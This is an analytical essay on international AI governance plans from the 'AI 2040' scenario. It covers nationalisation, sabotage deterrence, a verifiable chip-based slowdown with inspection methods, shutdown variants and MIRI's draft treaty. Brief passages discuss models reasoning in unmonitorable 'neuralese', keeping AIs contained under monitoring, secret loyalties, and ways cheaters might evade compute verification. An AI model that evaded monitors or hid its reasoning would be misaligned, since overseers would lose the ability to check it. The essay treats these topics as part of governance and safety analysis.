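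Plan B is the closest *AI 2040* comes to nationalisation. The President brings all American AI development into a single project under his own control and tries to stop any rival from reaching superintelligence first. Sabotage escalates, but China keeps going. By 2031 analysts expect China to succeed within the year, and the President has to choose between war and a handoff, in which people entrust further AI development to AIs more capable than themselves. *AI 2040* recommends that he refuse both and change plans. It ranks even a well-run Plan B below Plan A and Plan S, and says it could easily collapse into the open race of Plan D.

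Plan B widens America's lead only if the sabotage delays China more than China's response delays America. Suppose America is twelve months ahead and delays China by six months. Its lead grows to eighteen months, but if China then delays America by six months, the lead returns to twelve. Both countries would reach superintelligence later, which might help safety researchers, but having attacked each other, they would find it much harder to agree on anything afterwards.

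### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage alone would deter states from seeking sole control of a superintelligence. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. If a state came close to sole control, its frightened rivals would disable its project before it was finished. Projects are hard to protect because a fortified underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars.

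Plan B is meant to let America win, whereas MAIM is meant to stop anyone from winning. MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because a state must act before the threat exists, on its best guess about what a rival is building, while a nuclear power can wait to retaliate until an enemy has attacked.

A state may misjudge a rival's progress. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that chips and data centres are the easiest things to count but don't reveal better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost far less than its American counterparts, and senior US officials said it surprised them. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and be scattered across many labs. If AI improves twice as fast as before, a three-month-old report misses what used to be six months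 of progress. A state that finds a spy in its lab also can't easily tell whether the spy came to check on its work or to steal it.

A rough calculation shows how errors could lead a state to attack harmless projects. Suppose 5% of the projects it watches are real bids for superintelligence. Its analysts recognise 90% of these, but raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of all alarms would then be false. If the state thought missing a real bid was ten times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it would still attack when the alarm was raised. Not pursuing superintelligence would therefore not reliably keep a country safe, so countries would have less reason to hold back. Arnold adds that each side might strike early because it expected the other to.

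Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a data centre's code and report only whether it was breaking the rules. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 10% to 1%, only about one alarm in six would be false. Arnold objects that the AI inspectors don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

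It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, such as consumer services, and worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for the loop that drives an intelligence explosion. But research becomes automated gradually, as is already happening at Anthropic. The leading companies state their aims openly, yet no government is publicly known to have disabled their projects. Rival governments may not believe the companies, or their red line may be further ahead. Either way, the threat that *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the default has not visibly slowed the race. If nobody knows where the red line is, the threat may not deter anyone until a frightened government decides that someone has crossed it.

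To contain a conflict, the paper proposes an agreed ladder of responses: spying, covert sabotage, open sabotage, military force and then wider hostilities. States would make clear in advance what each step meant, build data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the steps short of military force to be enough.

But the lower steps don't deter very well. A victim may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault, so that it delays the victim's work without warning it. Open sabotage is a clear warning, but it puts the victim's leaders under public attack and gives them a reason to retaliate. They might still escalate past the lower steps even if they knew the ladder, particularly if they thought the other side was about to win everything.

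Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff needs no long treaty negotiations, only a shared understanding of the danger. But they propose much more to keep it stable, including inspections, understandings not to fortify data centres, and switches that states could use together to shut projects down. thezvi describes Plan A's arrangement for destroying data centres by prior agreement as a version of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want more capable AI to accept verification so that rivals will let them build it. Those states would then have to negotiate much of what Plan A proposes.

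## Plan A: a negotiated slowdown that both sides can check

Plan A assumes that the United States and China will each cheat if they can. Astral Codex Ten calls the deal "trustless", meaning it should benefit each side even if the other tries as hard as it can to break the terms. The deal therefore starts with chips and turns to research only later, because inspectors can count chips but not research.

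Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a model of two racing firms that suggests why good checks matter. In the model, a disaster that would ruin both firms becomes more likely as their technology advances. If each firm can see precisely enough what the other is doing, both eventually stop. But each would rather wait until it knows the other has stopped, because the first to stop runs the risk that its rival will find out too late or fail to respond sensibly. States that agreed to stop on the same day, and could quickly confirm that they had, would avoid much of this risk.

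### The terms in order

The first term gives the two governments joint control over new chips. A few companies, such as Nvidia and China's Huawei, design AI chips, and a few manufacturers make them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in America and SMIC in China. The governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to check that they did. Two countries are enough to start with because, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the think tank CNAS, they have 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI. But many of the best chips come from Taiwan, so its cooperation would matter from the start. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the agreement should eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

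The rules would mainly cover specialised AI chips, not phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the example of Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000. Someone could connect hundreds of smaller chips instead, but their limited memory and the delays between them would make the group much less useful than its combined speed suggests.

The second term is a shared count of the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

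This figure comes from modelling how much a cheat could hide, since nobody has tried such a search. The team's analysis, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional Research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving America unambiguous evidence of cheating. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives a median of about 0.5%. So 98.5% is near the pessimistic end of the team's range, although the range also assumes that American officials do their part well. The danger from the missing chips depends largely on how long the agreement lasts.

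Accounting for a fixed percentage of chips also becomes less reassuring as the world builds more of them. Suppose a hidden project becomes dangerous once it has 1.5 million advanced chips. If the world has 100 million, inspectors must account for 98.5% of them, but if it has a billion, they must account for 99.85%. In *AI 2040* the American limit alone reaches the equivalent of 5 billion H100s in 2032, so the inspectors in the factories would have to be very reliable by then.

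Under the third term, both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", and let in each other's inspectors. Companies then stop training new models. This first pause lasts about a year in *AI 2040*, but the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, bans large-scale AI research for only about six months of 2029. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, notes that people can keep using existing models and doing safety work during the pause.

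In the early 2030s, training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which the United States and China raise at the same time and by the same amount. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others still build the models, and people everywhere can use them. Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and officials from both agree to ban what *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic, calls "egregiously dangerous research directions". The plan leaves open who decides when the ceiling can safely rise.

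In the scenario, the models reach top-expert level in 2035, about five years into the deal, and the two countries pause again. The plan is to use this second pause to solve alignment, with help from the AIs themselves, while guards and monitoring keep those AIs inside their data centres. This takes until about 2040. People then hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use it for a coup. Human leaders still decide policy.

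Superintelligence follows soon after this handoff. Alexander admits that the finish is quick for the sake of the story, and says people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure. 80,000 Hours explains that Plan A lets the second pause continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

### How a data centre could show that it is not training

Most of these terms require inspectors to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Both use the same chips, so a visitor would see little difference. But they move data differently. An answer is a small amount of text, whereas training on thousands of chips requires them to keep exchanging huge updates to the model's weights.

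Plan A would use this difference by removing the fast network between racks in data centres that only do inference. Inspectors would also limit the speed of the slower network that remains. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, a full update is one terabyte. A rack could send that in one second at a terabyte per second, but it would need about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second, which is probably enough for text. A training run involves a great many updates. A cheater could compress the updates and send them less often. Researchers have trained smaller models this way, but it is unclear how well it would work across the thousands of racks in a frontier data centre.

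Inspectors could also require operators to wipe each rack's memory regularly, so that the rack couldn't gradually build up a new model. This is still hard. In an early test, Amodo Design, which builds verification tools, took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour.

Other methods check the work itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching a tap to every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. Nobody can recover the data from the hash, so the operator can give inspectors only the hashes and keep its data private. Later, the inspectors can pick a record at random,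 ask for the data behind it, and check that it produces the same hash. The operator can't swap in more innocent data because even a tiny change would produce a different hash.

Genuine data could still come from a forbidden model, so inspectors also need to repeat some of the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. The operator declares what it ran, and a small, isolated group of computers reruns a random sample of the recorded jobs and checks that the results match.

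The sample can be small. If inspectors repeat one job in a thousand, an operator who submits 1,000 false ones has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who submits 5,000 has a chance of less than 1%. But a match shows only that the declared program ran, and that program might be training a model in disguise. Plan A therefore includes a list of approved models and code. Inspectors could also limit the data any one job may use, since even a very long conversation contains only about a million tokens (words or parts of words), while a large training run uses trillions. The system overview adds resource accounting, in which inspectors compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time, since secret work would leave a gap between the two.

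The two sides must also agree on whose computers do the checking. AI chips already have some of the necessary features. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how a chip can prove that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates, and a sealed area inside it can prove what code is running there. But each side would have to trust that chips designed by the other's companies, such as Nvidia in America and Huawei in China, report accurately.

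Many recent designs avoid this by using separate devices and letting the inspecting country supply the computers that repeat the work. Those computers could leak the data centre owner's secrets, so the designs strictly limit how much data can leave them. These limits protect weights much better than ideas, because a description of an important new method might fit on a page.

### What inspectors can check already

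*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assessed which AI agreements states could verify. They thought states could already check that partners were pooling resources for a shared project as promised, but could not yet check compliance with rules about what a data centre computes. They expected this to become possible within about five years, given serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides had verified and could use for confidential checks.

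Harack and colleagues based these conclusions on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that companies could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. If the real problem is easier, the equipment might be ready sooner. They were less hopeful about AI in weapons and expected verification there to remain limited even after five years.

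The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a scientific advisory brief, is more optimistic about data centres. It says states could verify the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference "today or in the near future". The words "or in the near future" may explain much of the difference, since counting chips mainly takes records and access, whereas checking how much they are used for training or inference needs equipment that is still in development.

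Alexander says Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, which is faster than the Oxford timetable. The first pause makes this gap less serious. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, states could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research through declarations and physical inspections, without any access to one another's software. Inspectors can see, for example, that a network has been removed. Engineers could use the pause to install what the later rules require. If they were late, governments would have to extend the pause or resume training partly on trust.

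Much of the progress in 2026 has been in design. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. Tapping the much faster connections inside is harder and would probably have to happen in phases. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum system, which combines devices outside the chips with a separate checking cluster. Repeating work to check it requires computers that give exactly the same output each time, which ordinary AI systems often don't. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use repeatable methods for training, and Thinking Machines reports a loss of only 5%.

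The engineers also need governments to decide which claims they want to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists several possible claims, such as that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed safety tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Some tools can check many claims but others only one, so a late change in the treaty could make finished equipment useless.

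Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. But there may not be enough time, because no two rival governments have yet installed such a system and tried to defeat it, and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The scenario's deal comes after that, so a government that wanted the option of such a deal would have to pay for the equipment before deciding to negotiate.

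### Total research transparency

Under Plan A, companies would publish almost everything about AI training once it resumes, including their code, algorithms and experiments. The plan calls this total research transparency. Model weights, some of the training data and a few other details would stay secret, even from the researchers working on the models. Most people's conversations with AI would also stay private, although the operator would have to log riskier work, such as robot design or research relevant to engineered pandemics.

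The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* separates research from ordinary use. Most customers would use inference data centres, which accept any request but release only verified outputs from approved models. Training and experiments would happen in research data centres, where anyone could buy computing time, test a half-trained model or ask an AI to report on the internal records. Finished models would move to the inference data centres over a separate, fast channel, but outside users would receive information through a connection limited to about one megabyte per second. They would bid for space on this connection, and a public database would keep a copy of everything they took out.

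The slow connection may protect the weights less than the authors hope. Alexander says it would take decades to steal a model over the network. At one megabyte per second, a thief could copy about 32 terabytes in a year, so only a model of many hundreds of terabytes would take decades to steal. A one-terabyte model would take 12 days. But the thief would have to buy most of the bandwidth and disguise the weights from everyone who looked at the public copy. These obstacles are probably a better safeguard than the speed limit.

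Requiring companies to publish their research should make racing less profitable. At present a company that finds a better algorithm can sell a better model until its rivals find the algorithm too. If it had to publish the algorithm immediately, its rivals could also use it. The supplement gives the example of "neuralese". Today's models do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in neuralese, its own stream of numbers, might work better but would be harder to monitor. Companies have reason to research neuralese now because a rival might develop it first. If everything were public, each company could see that no rival was trying to develop it, and would gain no lasting advantage by trying itself.

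Some of the incentive would remain. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that even a short head start is valuable and that AI has advanced largely through open publication. Google, for instance, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers also like getting credit for their discoveries. According to one comment, co-author Romeo Dean has since accepted that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" must come from regulation. This concession is significant because it means transparency can support the limits on research but can't replace them.

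The better argument for transparency is that it would make rules easier to write and enforce. Officials now depend heavily on the companies' employees for technical advice. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could point out mistakes in a safety case, and a company planning a forbidden training run would have to fool all of them as well as the government's auditors. It would also be hard to train a secret loyalty into a model while outsiders watched every step.

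Planned Obsolescence supports this argument with a METR researcher's account of what it is like to investigate AI companies now. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to the risk of misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss them. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Total research transparency would let outsiders look for problems nobody had thought to ask about and see for themselves whether a company was breaking even a vague rule.

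The researcher still calls the proposal "a very tall order", because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. A more limited system of outside auditing seems more likely, perhaps with assessors working inside the companies. METR is working to develop such a system, yet its researcher thinks anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI. The account is good evidence that the current process works badly, though it can't show how well publishing everything would work.

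The main drawback is that people running a hidden project could also read the research. Two more secretive versions were considered. In filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a secure area and release edited reports. In algorithmic security, they can't leave and can send out only a minimal signal.

| Version | New algorithms that leak | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
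|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | About 14% | 0% |

The leak estimates come from the *Transparency Plan*, whose authors say they are not security experts, and the others come from *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*. *Five Counterintuitive Insights* labels the 67% as the share of algorithms "defended", but its later arithmetic works only if 67% is the share that leaks. If these guesses are roughly right, moving from total to filtered transparency would reduce leaks by less than a third, while the public would lose more than half of its information. The AI Futures Project chooses openness because it fears bad regulation more than hidden projects.

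Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research if competitors could copy it, so the plan includes public subsidies. And they might avoid tests that could embarrass them, because they could not hide the results.

### More chips instead of better algorithms

Although Plan A is meant to slow AI down, it relies on more compute for most of the progress toward top-expert-level AI, while regulators hold back better algorithms. This is because chips are easier to guard than algorithms, which a researcher can memorise and take elsewhere.

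Suppose a hidden project has 1% of the compute that the legal projects start with, and that AI needs a hundredfold gain to reach top-expert level. If the gain comes entirely from better algorithms and they all leak, the hidden project ends up where the legal ones began. If it comes entirely from more chips, the hidden project stays at 1% of that starting point.

Extra compute also makes it possible to use safer methods. Suppose a model that reasons in neuralese needs only half as much compute as one whose reasoning people can read. A company in a race would find it hard not to use neuralese. Under Plan A, both countries could ban it and use twice the compute to reach the same level. The extra compute is a safety tax, and neither country falls behind by accepting it because each can check that the other is doing the same.

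*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* argues that what people do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. The post gives a 95% chance of a "great future" after ten years of Plan A if governments carry it out well, 50% after ten years of crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These figures are one person's guesses. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A.

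But better algorithms are much harder to regulate than chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about how it made its AI smoother to use. The Indian regulator approves it, but academics begin to suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, some of whom are busy with other complaints, and by the time it acts, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. The commenter doubts that such rules could slow progress more than twofold and would rather have governments control chips, factories and chipmaking machines. Another commenter thinks that restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms kept improving.

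*Additional Research for Plan A* concedes that a version based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. The plan publishes algorithms because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. This reasoning is somewhat at odds with the plan's reliance on regulators to do the difficult job of holding algorithms back so that hidden projects stay weak. The plan would also leave the world with many more chips if the deal collapsed, so its authors want each side to be able to destroy the new ones.

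### Life during the slowdown

Plan A projects that the slowdown will feel extremely fast, with output growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. A footnote quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement has world output rising roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. Countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, partly so that none becomes strong enough to crush the others. They enforce the limit by restricting compute and robots and keeping AI-run industry in monitored zones. AIs take most white-collar jobs, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans are in paid work. According to Astral Codex Ten, everyone receives a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while the economy could grow fourfold at most, so the later figure is a poor guide to what people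 could buy. Kokotajlo expects material life to be very good but politics and ideology to change in ways that are hard to predict. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3% a year, which would leave far less money to compensate people who lost their jobs.

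## Plan S: what a shutdown would stop, and the argument against it

Plan S would give up most of that growth, because nobody would train the AIs that are supposed to produce it. Its other losses depend on what people mean by a shutdown. Some supporters would stop companies from training new models but leave today's chatbots running. Others would demolish the factories that make advanced chips.

### Four kinds of shutdown

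A treaty could combine several of these measures, but they restrict different things and would end in different ways.

| Kind of shutdown | What stays legal | How long it might last | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to new training | Using existing AI; research on algorithms | A few years, unless governments keep lowering the limit | A decision that training is safe, or methods so efficient that the limit stops mattering |
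| Halt to training and to research on algorithms | Using existing AI; building AI for particular jobs | Decades | Broad agreement that alignment works, or successful secret research |
| Cap on chip supply | Whatever training and research the available chips allow | 15 to 30 years, on one commenter's guess | A higher cap, or algorithms that need few chips |
| Dismantling of chip production | Computing on older or surviving chips | At least the decade or so it would take to rebuild | A decision to rebuild, or a hidden stock of chips |

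The simplest form of shutdown is a halt to training. Governments would forbid training runs above a certain number of calculations, but people could keep using existing models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of such a rule, which borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The aim was to delay far more powerful AI until experts and policymakers were confident it was safe.

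A fixed limit would become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations now would take a hundredth as many in a little over four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually they would have to enforce it on home computers.

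Banning research on better algorithms would keep the limit meaningful for much longer. It would also be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to track people and ideas as well as chips. Even one leak could do a lot of damage. The transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

A cap on chip supply restricts hardware but not ideas. AI chips typically last only a few years, so if factories made fewer of them, the world's stock would soon shrink. Research could stay legal, but it would slow because researchers would have little hardware for experiments. The cap would fail if somebody found a kind of AI that needed few chips.

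The most far-reaching option is dismantling. One reader of *AI 2040* suggested destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the factories, the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the equipment for building those machines. Governments would also split up the teams that run the factories and equipment, so that their know-how was lost. The appeal is that a collapse of the deal would then do much less harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that wanted to race again might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other countries would see the rebuilding under way.

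The scenario's team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of hidden projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would have little influence under Plan A, where the legal projects have vastly more. If the world had destroyed its chips, the same project might be the most powerful in existence. If its algorithms improved tenfold or a hundredfold over ten years, it could be close to automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating. Dismantling the chips therefore slows down anyone who breaks the agreement openly, but gives a larger advantage to anyone who breaks it in secret and succeeds.

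### The version in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* describes a shutdown only briefly. In the version its authors find most attractive, which Eli Lifland has since explained, nobody would make AI more capable for at least three to five years. Development would then resume, first to top-expert level and later to superintelligence, but much more slowly than in Plan A.

Lifland thinks Plan S would be a big improvement on racing, sabotage or using up a lead. He likes it mainly because the opening pause is simple and therefore hard to get wrong, whereas under Plan A somebody could misjudge a model and let development go too fast. He ranks Plan S below Plan A mainly because he sees a serious risk that the deal will collapse or lose much of its effect. thezvi reports a related reason, that the authors think a deal has to keep moving forward and give people some sort of benefit to survive. If failure were very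 unlikely, Lifland would consider the two plans about equally good, and Plan S might be better.

Lifland would still want superintelligence in the end, probably within 30 to 100 years. Pandemics, nuclear war and hidden AI projects would still threaten people during a shutdown. His version of Plan S is therefore a long delay with a planned restart. He gives only an outline, however, and MIRI's draft treaty shows in more detail what a government would be signing.

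### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the treaty in Scher and colleagues' report. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods. The treaty therefore has to cover the whole world. America and China would lead it as the first two members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

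Training runs above 10^24 calculations would be illegal. That is a hundredth of the level at which the Biden administration required companies to report safety tests, and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they set a low limit on calculations instead.

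Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The developer would first have to show officials all its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models already exceeded the limit. People could keep using them, but nobody could add more than 10^23 calculations of training to any of them. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety tests.

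Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility under constant monitoring. Groups of chips below this limit could stay where they were, because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24. Private owners would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay in place, while owners of smaller clusters above the limit would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

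Small clusters are a weak point. The treaty gives countries 120 days to find and collect every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows about two years for those between 16 and 100 chips. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could finish an illegal training run in 117 days. With 2025 algorithms, the result would probably be harmless, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous. But if secret research continued, such a run would become more dangerous every year.

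New chips would go straight from monitored factories to declared facilities. The Council could also cap yearly production, allowing enough to replace old chips and a modest increase for approved uses. This would lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to break or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips for the same reason, but were not convinced the extra time was worth losing everything people use the chips for.

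The treaty would also restrict research in four areas:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI;
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites;
- better methods of making AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

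Scher and colleagues would enforce these rules by monitoring researchers, since few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and an offer of asylum. Researchers could be supported as well as monitored, as in the 1990s, when an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. These measures would probably catch a large project, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people trying out a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

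### Enforcing and ending the treaty

A country that broke the rules would normally face sanctions and visa bans first. If those failed, any member could sabotage its project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres as a last resort. The attacker would have to explain its actions publicly, limit the damage and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of 2025 as precedents. These are not entirely reassuring, because bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres would be very different, and members might break their promise not to retaliate once an attack had happened.

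The treaty is also weakest at policing its two most important members, the United States and China. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so as the draft is worded, either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both would keep their own spies and satellites, and Scher and colleagues expect them to rely heavily on these. But if one country vetoed an inspection, the other could not settle its suspicion.

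The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. The remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Governments that wanted a stronger safeguard could fit each other's data centres with kill switches, or put the most important ones in third countries.

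Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve. Experts would have to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse would have to be in place, along with a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. These conditions are open to negotiation, and in practice America and China would both have to agree to restart, so either could prolong the halt. Scher and colleagues think it may need to last for decades, and that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

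The draft's assumption that existing models can safely keep running is already out of date. In August 2025, those models did not appear able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues warned that if companies trained models that could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used AI as well as what they trained, which would be more invasive and might prove impossible. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that such models now exist. A shutdown that began today would have to monitor everyday use of the best models, restrict who could use them or switch them off, which makes it harder to promise that existing AI would keep running.

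### Making people smarter

A shutdown gains time, but somebody still has to solve alignment. If Nate Soares is right that people working with AIs would probably settle on wrong answers, more years of the same work may not help much. Some supporters of a long shutdown would therefore use the time to make people more intelligent. More able researchers might solve the problem themselves, or at least recognise a bad solution. People also have long experience of judging human motives, while nobody can yet reliably check the motives of an AI.

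Genetic methods have the most detailed case behind them. Some parents already choose among embryos partly by genetic scores for intelligence, but the effect so far is very mild. One advocate of more powerful methods thinks they would very likely raise a child's intelligence by two standard deviations in a single generation, and fairly likely by three to six. A gain of two would put an otherwise average child ahead of about 98% of people, and a gain of six would put the child at a level that about one person in a billion reaches. Six is a long way to extrapolate, and the advocate concedes that the effects of many helpful genes might stop adding up.

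Even if the methods work, they would take decades to help. If researchers need 10 to 20 years to develop a safe method, and the first children need another 25 to grow up and learn the field, those children would start work on alignment 35 to 45 years after the shutdown began. That might fit MIRI's treaty, but not a halt of three to five years. Enhancing adults would be quicker if anyone could do it, but a researcher who once proposed a way now calls that proposal very overoptimistic and thinks it would need big breakthroughs. Brain implants also seem unlikely to add much soon. Uploads, working copies of human minds on computers, would need a great deal of research that nobody knows how to do.

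A programme to produce more intelligent children would also be politically difficult. People who think a shutdown could last sometimes cite human cloning and eugenics as things the world has largely agreed not to pursue, and the programme would run into the same taboo.

Enhancing human intelligence does not clearly separate the two plans. One defender of Plan A says he would like to pause until people had become more intelligent, and that Plan A could fall back on this if researchers couldn't safely get useful work from AIs. The difference from Plan S is that he would try using AIs first.

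### Whether the two plans are really different

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong and leans towards a shutdown, doubts that the plans are far apart. Both begin with the same difficult step, in which governments gather AI chips where others can inspect them. He argues that governments that had done everything in Plan A would be only two or three steps from a shutdown, and that it would be odd if those steps were the impossible ones. Both plans also aim to build superintelligence eventually. MIRI's treaty gives little detail on how, but it sets up a body that can change the rules once researchers produce credible safety cases, and Arnold thinks better-informed people should make that decision later.

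A defender of Plan A replied that if such a body started approving AI development, the world would basically be back in Plan A. He would also approve development sooner, because he would accept a safety case based on control, meaning evidence that guards and monitoring would stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it tried, whereas MIRI wants evidence that alignment works. He thinks safety research on today's kind of AI is the best way out of the pause, so he considers it a major drawback that the treaty would slow that research.

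| | Plan A | Lifland's Plan S | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First halt | About 1 year | At least 3 to 5 years | No fixed end; possibly decades |
| Most capable AI allowed before alignment is solved | Top-expert level | Top-expert level, reached more slowly | Roughly what exists when the treaty starts |
| Research on general-purpose AI | Public, with regulators holding back dangerous work | Not specified | Mostly illegal or closely monitored |
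| Supply of AI chips | Grows enormously | Not specified | Replacement and modest growth |

Arnold seems right about Lifland's version, which is close to Plan A with a longer first pause and a lower speed limit. He is less convincing about MIRI's, because building millions of top-expert-level AIs and using them to work on alignment is a risk that MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent. Five years of Plan A would also leave the world with far more chips and a public library of algorithms that nobody could take back. Each year of Plan A would therefore make a later shutdown harder to enforce, whereas governments could move from a shutdown to Plan A whenever they agreed to restart.

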